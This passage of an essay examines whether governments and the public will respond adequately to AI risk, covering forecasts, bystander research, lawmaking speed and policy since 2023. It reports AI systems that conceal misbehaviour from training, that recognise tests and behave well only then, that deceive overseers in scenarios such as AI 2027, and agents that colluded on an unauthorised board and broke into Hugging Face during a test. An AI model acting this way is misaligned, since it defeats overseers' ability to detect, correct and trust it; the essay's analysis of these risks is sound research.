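Barnett's evidence should change a forecast of ruin only if the forecast assumes that people will do little. Seven months earlier, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had denied that his forecast assumed this. He had published ten reasons to expect AGI to end in ruin. Schubert noticed that nine were about AI systems and only one, which Bensinger discussed in less detail, was about society's response. Schubert thought the list worked better as a warning than as a prediction. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, thought the institute's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science.

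Bensinger (2023), in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, replied that he made strong claims about two problems, alignment and deployment, and only weak claims about society. The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. The deployment problem is what to do once many groups can build systems that could kill everyone. His argument about deployment needs only a modest claim about people, such as that at least one of fifty large AI companies able to use dangerous AGI would do so.

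The assumption that at least one company will use such a system seems modest. If each of fifty companies has a 5% chance of using one and decides independently, the chance that at least one does is 92%. But critics object that the decisions may not be independent, because one law or one terrible accident could stop all fifty at once.

Bensinger didn't assume that people would do nothing. He was unsure whether they would panic and ban things, but thought that a panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or by twenty if things went amazingly well. He would still expect a catastrophe if superintelligence arrived in 2055 instead of 2035. Schubert argued that the outcome depends on society's response, which is uncertain, so the outcome is also uncertain and the probability of doom can't be very high. Bensinger agreed that this uncertainty was one of his main reasons for hope. But he thought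 avoiding ruin required a response so much larger and stranger than anything people had done before that he could be fairly confident they wouldn't manage it.

Schubert's argument works only if the responses people are likely to make would change the outcome. Suppose two forecasters agree on how people will react but disagree on how hard alignment is. The figures are invented:

| Response | Probability | Risk if alignment is very hard | Risk if alignment is easier |
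|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 45% | 95% | 95% |
| Ordinary regulation | 45% | 90% | 20% |
| Worldwide halt | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| **Overall** | | **85%** | **54%** |

Suppose Barnett convinces both forecasters that governments will at least regulate, so they raise the chance of ordinary regulation to 90%. The forecaster who thinks alignment is very hard lowers their estimate only from 85% to 83%, while the other lowers theirs from 54% to 20%. Barnett acknowledged that alignment might be that hard, but saw no strong evidence for it.

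Still, the 10% in the table is a claim about society, and the pessimists' conclusion depends on it being low. Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that he had no detailed predictions of government behaviour and was only sceptical of political events "that go better than any political thing has ever gone before". Yet in a 2021 comment he wrote that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to gain significant time, and that nobody would come close to one before the world ended. He later accepted that cooperation on the scale of the First World War might be enough to control AI chips, because the supply depends on one maker of the machines that print them. *The Problem*, a later summary of the case for alarm, argues that governments have been slow to react but that a sufficiently aggressive policy could avert catastrophe. On this view, ruin could come even if society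 paid attention, but a very large response could still prevent it.

### People who respond to the wrong evidence

Other writers expect people to respond often and still fail. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Karnofsky 2023) describes a world that tries to avert disaster but doesn't succeed. Holden Karnofsky was then helping to lead Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk.

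Holden Karnofsky's story on his blog Cold Takes begins with customer service AI systems that give false information and insult people. Companies train them to stop, complaints become rarer, and some observers conclude that market forces are enough to keep AI safe. Later, more capable systems fake data to make their inventions look better, steal money when asked to earn it, and manipulate the people who train them. The companies again train against this behaviour, but the training rewards systems for not getting caught, so some learn to plan further ahead and misbehave only when nobody will find out. When one employee warns of disaster, another shows her a chart on which dangerous incidents have fallen almost to zero.

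Suppose a company's AI systems misbehave 1,000 times a year and the company detects 500 cases. Training then cuts detected cases by 90%, so the company's chart falls from 500 to 50. If the systems have really stopped misbehaving in those 450 cases, 550 remain. If they have stopped in only half of them and learned to hide the rest, 775 remain, but the chart looks the same. The company responds to every problem it detects, but in the second case half of the improvement on its chart comes from concealment.

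A reader of *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* on LessWrong found its scenario improbable. The reader argued that developers could separate the part of a system that makes plans from the part that carries them out, so that a person could reject a plan to steal. Banks would also notice missing money and call the police, and firms would fear lawsuits. The reader doubted that so many people could know about the risks and still fail to take precautions. Karnofsky, who wrote the piece, answered that such safeguards take time and money, and that companies would be tempted to skip them once systems performed well without them. He also thought that the scenario could play out in a few years, faster than governments usually design rules for a new problem. But he conceded that it assumes relatively little awareness of the risks until late.

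That concession matters because Karnofsky's story is a conditional forecast. If Barnett is right about 2023, awareness came earlier than Karnofsky assumed. In a more hopeful companion piece, *Success without dignity*, he gives humanity a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the communities and research fields working on misaligned AI hardly grow. An inattentive society might therefore survive if alignment turns out to be easy enough.

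*People will try to make ASI*, an essay written partly as a dialogue, argues that awareness of the danger from artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, wouldn't help much. One speaker expects warning shots, small catastrophes that come before large ones and reveal the danger, and expects people to coordinate once they see them. The other answers that companies have strong reasons not to believe in the danger, and that people quickly get used to each new AI ability. She also expects governments and companies to respond to a warning shot by hurrying, so that a rival doesn't get the technology first.

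This last point is the most serious, because it describes a response that a warning makes worse. Her historical evidence is weaker. She cites nuclear close calls, engineered viruses and climate change, which people remember because something went wrong or nearly did. Nuclear powers have also avoided nuclear war since 1945, and climate policy has slowed the growth of emissions, though not by enough.

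### Gradual scenarios without opposition

Some recent writers describe scenarios in which people lose control of the world gradually, with no sudden takeover. Society would then have much more time to respond, so its failure to do so needs more explanation. Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios don't provide one. His plainest example is Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of AI improving itself up to a technological singularity, which they say assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. But he concentrates on two more detailed accounts.

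The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an accumulation of smaller harms. In the second scenario, AI systems manipulate people, weaken digital and biological security, spread surveillance, erode trust, destabilise the economy and infringe rights. Each harm makes society less able to withstand the others, until some shock causes a collapse. She compares this to a frog in slowly heating water.

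Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call their version "gradual disempowerment", and it doesn't require any AI system to plan a takeover. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, and changes in one area speed up changes in the others. For example, a company that automates its work gains money to influence politics, and a government that needs fewer workers can give them less attention.

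Jedlička objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. He also expects opposing feedback, because people interpret their situation, organise and fight back. In Britain, the Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers. Others will depend on AI companies for their income or grow attached to AI companions, so he imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, whereas the gradual accounts describe one global decline.

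He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which fear or hope about advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives and could prevent it from arriving, which would make the technological singularity a self-defeating prediction. The response function would jump, as it does in the dam example when the council releases money at a threshold.

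Kulveit and colleagues have a good answer. Strikes work because employers need the workers, and their scenario is about what happens when nobody needs them any more. They expect that by then AI would also be helping the police keep any revolution in check. People would have to mobilise while their labour is still needed. The Luddites' defeat fits this answer quite well, since Parliament made breaking the machines punishable by death and the mills kept using them. The Hollywood writers' strike fits Jedlička's view better, because the writers won limits on the use of AI, but in 2023 the studios couldn't yet do without them. So the dispute is largely about whether people will notice early enough.

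Kasirzadeh could answer that conflict is one way harms accumulate. If angry workers sabotage data centres and governments respond with more surveillance, trust and stability decline further. Jedlička partly accepts this, since he expects some conflicts to turn violent and says that a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also overstates the charge that the two accounts contain only harmful feedback, because he acknowledges elsewhere that both mention ways for governments to intervene. He shows that a smooth decline is less likely than these accounts suggest, but he gives no probabilities, and a more turbulent one might not end better.

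### Scenarios that include a response

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, shows that a catastrophe story can include a lot of public and government reaction. The American public dislikes AI from early on, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. A whistleblower causes an uproar by revealing that the leading company's newest system appears to be misaligned. The government then sets up an oversight committee, which has to choose between slowing down and racing on to stay ahead of China.

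The story then splits into two endings. If the committee keeps racing, the AI systems deceive their overseers, gain control of the economy and the armed forces, and kill almost everyone in 2030. If it slows down, the company restricts the suspect system, brings in outside researchers and builds safer models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a small group holds enormous power. Kokotajlo's team wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them, then worked out how people could keep control from the same starting point.

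Society pays attention in *AI 2027*, and its fate depends on a decision by a few people under pressure from a rival. *AI 2027* may still underrate the response, for example by underestimating the chance of a treaty with China. A critic would have to say which step in the scenario is wrong, and couldn't simply object that it ignores how people respond.

Some sceptics make the opposite assumption, that people will step in when they need to. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* for the magazine *Noema* after the extinction statement of May 2023. They call extinction by a rogue superintelligence very unlikely, partly because there are "natural checkpoints" on the way to it. An AI would need automated mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping before it could do without people. To kill huge numbers of people, it would need control of weapons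 of mass destruction. People would have to build these things, and could refuse. Richards and colleagues conclude that we'll know in advance when the danger becomes more credible, and that for now it shouldn't be a global priority.

These checkpoints are real physical constraints, and a forecast that ignores them is too pessimistic, but they protect people only if somebody stops at them. Each step towards an automated economy would make money for whoever took it, and no single step would look decisive. Colombia's plan for Armero also relied on a checkpoint, the eruption itself, but most residents never left. Richards and colleagues consider that an AI could manipulate people into building what it needs, and recommend teaching the public to recognise manipulation. That is sensible, but it means acting now on a danger they want others to treat as distant.

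### How much of the disagreement is about society

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, estimated a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics, most of whom had excellent forecasting records, estimated 0.12%.

Different expectations about society can't plausibly explain a gap this large on their own. Suppose both groups thought the risk was 25% without a serious response and that a serious response would eliminate it. The concerned group would then have to put the chance of such a response at 20%, and the sceptics at 99.5%. Hardly anyone is that confident that governments will act, so the two groups must also have disagreed about the technology.

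Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied why guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026 disagreed about AI. They had language models break the guests' arguments into premises and compare each optimist's argument about existential risk with each pessimist's. About 40% of the basic disagreements concerned what causes what, 26% concerned what will happen, and only 11% concerned values. Fourteen of the pessimists' arguments relied on a superintelligence whose goals leave no place for people, and eleven relied on technology outpacing human oversight. These counts suggest that opinions about people's ability to keep up matter, but they don't measure how much, because the categories don't separate claims about AI from claims about society. Podcast guests also don't say how much weight they give each reason.

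Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told Lex Fridman that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Koçak and colleagues trace part of the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy to whether the history of countermeasures applies to a danger that leaves no second chance.

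## Why danger from advanced AI may be hard to see and act on

Engineers built the spam filters LeCun cites after everyone had seen spam. People can develop countermeasures only if they notice a danger, agree that it is real, and have enough time to finish the work. Some writers think advanced AI will make all of this unusually hard, and others have responded to their arguments.

### The smoke-filled room

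The psychologists Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then piped in smoke through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who were told to ignore it. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each student in these groups had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in 98% of groups.

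The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees only calm faces, and concludes that nothing is wrong.

Yudkowsky thinks fear of looking foolish keeps people from acting on danger from AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave the building when an alarm rings, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going. He predicted that AI would never produce a signal like this before AGI existed, because people could dispute every earlier sign.

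Some people once thought that a computer couldn't become world chess champion without progress towards general intelligence. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that chess didn't require such progress. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists other milestones that people had proposed as signs that AGI was near, such as playing Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI systems have reached them without persuading most people that AGI is close. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was another proposed sign. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored high enough to win one, but experts still disagreed about how far away AGI was.

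Yudkowsky also argues that even the people developing a technology misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Two examples don't show how often experts make this mistake, and Yudkowsky admits that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He argues that the forecast felt the same to them either way.

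Eliezer Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that systems wouldn't reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. Systems reached about 90% in 2019, soon after the two years had passed.

If no agreed signal is coming, people who wait for one will wait until it is too late. Yudkowsky suggests a way to check whether doubt about the danger is really what holds someone back. A person who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years imagines that everyone else believes this too and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, the person was mostly afraid of looking foolish.

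### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, doubts that people need a fire alarm. Grace (2021) points out that real alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks alarms work mainly by waking sleepers, giving people an excuse to leave, and making them expect trouble from the authorities if they stay.

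She argues that the fear of looking frightened slows people down but doesn't paralyse them. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and concern grows as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment. She finds no single moment of alarm behind the response to climate change, the ozone hole or COVID-19. Biologists restricted some early experiments that combined DNA from different species after a few of them raised concerns, though others objected to the end.

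Later research on bystanders mostly supports her. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes a 1981 review in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% helped when alone and fewer than 53% in groups, so many people still helped when others were present.

The bystander effect also depends on how dangerous the situation is. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a more recent review showed that the effect doesn't hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, and security camera footage from three countries showed that somebody intervened in nine out of ten violent incidents. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* describes the review's finding more cautiously, as a "less pronounced" effect when people see the situation as dangerous. On either reading, the presence of others matters least when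 the danger is obvious. This supports Grace's argument less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky expects the danger from AI to stay ambiguous.

Grace's historical examples also include slow responses. Governments took over a decade after the first warnings about CFCs to agree on a treaty, and Western countries delayed their responses to COVID-19 by weeks in early 2020. She concedes that the ordinary process "doesn’t look obviously up to the challenge".

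Yudkowsky expects institutions that have failed badly once to fail again after the next warning. He calls this the law of continued failure. Britain locked down late twice in 2020, which fits the law. But South Korea handled MERS poorly in 2015 and was much better prepared for COVID-19, so the law has exceptions.

Some of his other expectations were also too gloomy. He thought AGI had a good chance of coming out of a secret project with little warning, and he expected the heads of AI laboratories to dismiss fears of extinction until the end. Instead, companies have sold each generation of systems to the public, and in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on the risk of extinction. His narrower claim has held up, since experts still haven't agreed on any sign that would settle the matter.

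People could agree on a warning sign in advance. A reader's summary under *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong version of Grace's essay, highlights her suggestion that people could build alarms for AI, just as people built real fire alarms and schools drill children to obey them. Grace adds that someone who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't look frightened. But such a rule needs a trigger, which for AI would usually be a test result.

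### Systems that recognise a test

A smoke detector works because smoke doesn't behave differently near detectors, but an AI system might behave differently during a test if it can tell the test from real use and has a reason to look safe. A misaligned system that could do this would pass its tests and cause harm later.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked AI systems which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs for a group of governments, stated in its 2026 edition that it had become more common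 for systems to distinguish tests from real use.

Suppose developers think a new system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that a safe system passes their tests 95% of the time and a misaligned one only 10%. If the new system passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 3%. But suppose a misaligned system recognises half of the tests and always behaves well in those. It then passes 55% of the time, and the chance that a system that passes is misaligned is about 13%. Developers who ignored test recognition would underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

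Needham and colleagues asked systems directly whether a transcript came from a test, so their results don't show that any system changes its behaviour when it notices one. A system may be able to answer that question but never consider it unless asked, or it may notice a test and behave the same. Real use also provides evidence, because hundreds of millions of people use these systems and somebody will notice misbehaviour that happens often.

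However, users can report only the misbehavior they notice. The systems in Karnofsky's story misbehave only when nobody will find out, and a system might behave well for years because it hasn't yet had an opportunity worth taking. The incidents people report are therefore better evidence about clumsy systems than about careful ones. Barnett expects regulators to adapt if deception proves hard to detect, but they would first have to learn that deception was going undetected.

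### Lawmaking and doubling times

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, a little over 63 months later, on 2 August 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

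Later estimates are faster. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at about four months, using the length of task that systems complete 80% of the time. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put it at 89 days for the period since 2024. The table shows how far a system that could do one-hour tasks would advance in 63 months at each rate:

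| Doubling time | Doublings | Length of task at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9 | about 3 months of full-time work |
| 4 months | 16 | about 30 years |
| 89 days | 22 | about 1,700 years |

The last two rows assume that the trend continues at its fastest recent rate for five years, which it may not, so they are not forecasts. METR (May 2026) also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few long tasks. The table does show that a law can take so long that lawmakers can't know what kind of system it will govern. The April 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared 19 months later.

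But this example also shows lawmakers adapting. The European Parliament and member states added rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act. They also let the Commission change, without a new law, the computing power threshold above which a model faces the strictest duties. Governments can move much faster when they're frightened. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 became law six days after it was introduced in Parliament.

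Task length doesn't measure danger either. A system that can complete a week-long software task can't necessarily run a power plant or build a weapon, and the physical checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe don't get twice as easy to pass every few months.

Slow lawmaking needn't be fatal if people agree that there is an emergency. The British parliament passed its emergency coronavirus law in March 2020, when people were already dying in British hospitals. Without an agreed sign of danger, or visible deaths, legislators would probably keep to their usual pace, and a few months of delay would matter more than it did for the ozone layer.

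### Benefits that arrive first

A company that uses AI to write software saves money within weeks. If the same technology later leads to a catastrophe, the harm will come years later and fall mostly on other people. Every improvement also gives more users and investors a reason to oppose limits. Canada's cod fishery had the same problem, because a lower catch limit would have immediately cost the fishing towns income for fish that might appear later.

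CFCs had been used in refrigerators for some forty years before anyone suspected them of harming ozone, but that delay didn't prevent action. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals that did the same job. People who want the abilities of a more powerful AI system can't get them from a weaker one. A closer substitute would be an equally capable system that its developers knew to be safe, but they don't yet know how to establish that a system is safe.

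Some harms from AI are already here. People have lost money to faked voices and had their faces put into sexual images, and artists and writers complain that companies trained AI on their work without permission. These harms create opponents of AI long before any catastrophe, but they may also draw regulators' attention away from catastrophic risk, since a rule against fake images does nothing about a misaligned system. Yudkowsky predicted that any public panic would be about "relatively trivial dangers". The phrase is unfair to the victims, but he may be right about what the rules will cover.

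### Experts who disagree about what would count as evidence

Politicians who ask experts about AI get incompatible answers. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the present course is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They want governments to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and eventually to use it. They call the public and policymakers "extremely unprepared".

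Matthew Barnett, who criticised the assumption of an inattentive humanity, founded Mechanize with Erdil and Besiroglu to automate work with AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), the three answer critics who say that their work will destroy the world. They object that no observation could prove these stories of doom wrong. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that they were insisting on empirical evidence and dismissing all other arguments.

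In 1974 chemists disagreed about how much ozone CFCs would destroy, but they knew that measurements of the stratosphere could settle it. The two Barnetts disagree about whether the good behaviour of present systems is evidence about much more capable ones, and more observations of present systems won't settle their disagreement.

Surveys suggest that most researchers are somewhere in between. Grace cites a survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI will destroy the world or do something equally bad. But such figures depend on the wording of the question. In the same survey, which Grace helped to run, one group of researchers estimated that it would take 44 years for machines to have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Another group, asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, said 121 years.

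Yudkowsky took the 77-year gap as a sign that researchers were giving answers that sounded respectable. A commenter under his essay suggested, more simply, that researchers in the second group, who had first given dates for several occupations, may have felt obliged to give a later date for all occupations together. Either way, a legislator shouldn't put much weight on any single number from a survey.

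### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early on weak evidence, their rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but strong evidence may come too late for them to protect anyone. President Ford's swine flu vaccinations of 1976 are an example of acting too early, and the Canadian cod limits are an example of waiting too long.

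Suppose early rules cost 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. A government that waits will pay the 1 unit only if clear evidence arrives, but will suffer the catastrophe if the danger is real and the evidence comes too late. If the danger has a 10% chance of being real, waiting is better only if the chance of clear evidence arriving in time is above 91%. At 1%, waiting is better even with a slim chance of timely evidence. The concerned forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the risk above 10% and the sceptics put it below 1%, so the two groups could agree on this calculation and still recommend opposite policies.

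The dilemma is less severe if some measures are worth taking on either view. Requiring companies to report serious incidents is a small burden and gives governments evidence they lack. Barnett and Scher make a similar argument for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt AI development if governments decide to. They think even people who see no need for a halt should want that option. An Off Switch would be far more burdensome than incident reporting, since governments would have to track specialised chips around the world, and some people would fear that governments would use it without good reason.

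### Five dangers and Schubert's conditions

The scores in this table are rough judgements of how strongly each of Schubert's five conditions for real sleepwalking stood in the way of a response:

| Condition | Ozone | Y2K | COVID-19 | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast to react | Low | Low | High | Low | Medium to high |
| Uncertain or hard to observe | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
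| Not salient enough | Medium | Low | High, then low | High | Medium |
| Conflict or free-riding | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Technically harder than expected | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Unknown |

AI scores medium to high on speed because companies have released better systems gradually for years, but the time between releases has become shorter. If systems began to speed up research on their own successors, governments might have months to respond instead of years.

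Danger from advanced AI is hard to observe because systems may recognise when they are being tested, experts disagree about what the results mean, and there is no single measurement comparable to the Halley Bay ozone readings, which fell by a third.

AI is more salient than climate change was in its first decades, because people use AI every day and hear about it constantly. But people can be interested in AI without ranking its dangers above jobs or prices.

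Companies and countries fear what rivals will do with AI if they stop developing it, which is a serious obstacle to agreement. A country that halted AI might expect to lose military and economic power, whereas one that cut CFCs lost little to those that didn't. The situation is closer to July 1914, when each government thought that waiting would help its enemies. Agreement is easier than it was for climate change in one respect, because only a few companies can build the most capable systems, and they depend on chips from even fewer suppliers.

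No one knows how hard alignment is, and people still disagree about it. Bensinger thinks it is so hard that ordinary regulation would barely change the outcome, while Karnofsky thinks people might get through without an exceptional effort.

Counting the highs in the table doesn't give a probability, because the conditions aren't independent. A danger that people can't observe is also less salient, and countries find it harder to check whether others are keeping an agreement about it. The closest precedent is climate change. It scores high on salience and conflict, and governments have slowed the growth of emissions without stopping it. So expecting a weaker response to AI than to ozone depletion isn't in itself sleepwalk bias.

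### What people already notice

However, many Americans are already worried about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey, also in 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

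Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for years that ordinary people grasp the basic worry easily. He has told Uber drivers, academics he happened to meet and strangers at public events that things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble. Critch thinks many people who worry about AI risk have underrated everyone else, and have favoured more drastic plans as a result. If he is right, this is sleepwalk bias in the people Schubert was writing about.

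One critic replied that it is also easy to convince people that aliens visit Earth or that lottery tickets are worth buying. Someone who agrees in conversation that AI could kill everyone may not expect it the way they expect rain. The critic also doubted that people who accepted the short argument would know which actions would help, because the usual objections to it take longer to answer.

The polls fit both views. Pew's question wasn't about extinction, so most Americans who said they were concerned weren't necessarily thinking of it. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone named AI. In Pew's international survey that year, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. A worldwide agreement would need the support of governments whose voters are less worried.

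Dangerous behaviour by AI systems has also become public. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test the month before. These agents were not hiding their abilities in order to pass a test. The incident makes it hard to maintain that there are no visible warning signs, although people can still disagree about whether it points to a larger danger.

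## How governments and companies have responded to AI warnings since 2023

In Hobbhahn's 2022 story, a medical AI model hacks a large cluster of computers and the public soon forgets about it. Something similar happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could attack computer systems, and several hundred of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Ten days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill in response. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training twice and the president had met the heads of the largest AI companies. Hobbhahn had also testified about misaligned AI in the US Senate, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

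People did pay attention to the warnings, but Barnett had also predicted that governments would regulate AI and tighten the rules as it became more powerful. The record since 2023 only partly supports that prediction.

### Rules made and rules withdrawn

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, which asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No laboratory stopped. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May. The table gives the main responses up to the end of 2025, with the delay counted from the first letter:

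| Response | Delay | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pledges to pause if its safeguards fall behind | 6 months | No | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
| US executive order on AI safety | 7 months | Yes | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute opens | 7 months | No | Still testing models, under a new name |
| EU AI Act enters into force | 16 months | Yes | In force, but some duties start 12 to 16 months late |
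| California legislature's SB 1047 | 18 months | Would have been | The governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 | 30 months | Yes | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 33 months | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The letter didn't cause all of these. The European Commission, for example, had proposed the AI Act two years earlier.

David Krueger, the computer scientist who initiated the statement on extinction, told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he had hoped for "more of a reaction from governments". He joined the founding team of the UK institute but left in early 2024, partly because he could no longer speak to the public as he wanted. He also thought the institute's safety tests were too immature to rely on and would give false assurance.

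President Biden's executive order required companies training the largest models to tell the government and share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* predicted that he would probably restore some of it. In a sense he did on 2 June 2026, when he told agencies to set up a scheme through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the order for not publicly defining the models it covers,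 and for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standards and decide which models meet them.

The federal government demanded reports in 2023, when AI had done little harm, but in 2026 it only invites companies to cooperate. Barnett had predicted that its demands would start weak and grow stronger.

California moved toward regulating AI, though slowly. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Yoshua Bengio took the veto as a sign of growing apathy among governments, according to Bend Bulletin's *AI deceives to survive. Does anybody care?* (2025). In September 2025, four months after that column appeared, Newsom signed SB 53, a less demanding law that requires companies to publish their plans for managing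 catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois has since required safety audits, and in the autumn of 2026 California set up a process for approving AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Congress could easily have blocked these state laws. In May 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. They dropped the attempt after Republican senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*.

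The European Union kept its AI Act but postponed part of it. Duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier moved them to December 2027, and a second group of duties to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk, still apply, and they require companies to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But the scope of this duty is legally uncertain because it depends on a single definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

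### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face reported it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

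This table counts the delay from the last day of the attack:

| Response | Days | Binding? | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discloses its agents' part | 8 | No | More disclosures followed |
| Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 10 | Only if it becomes law | In committee |
| OpenAI announces a pause in training | 36 | No | Over |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slower pace | 61 | No | Anthropic has let in outside evaluators |
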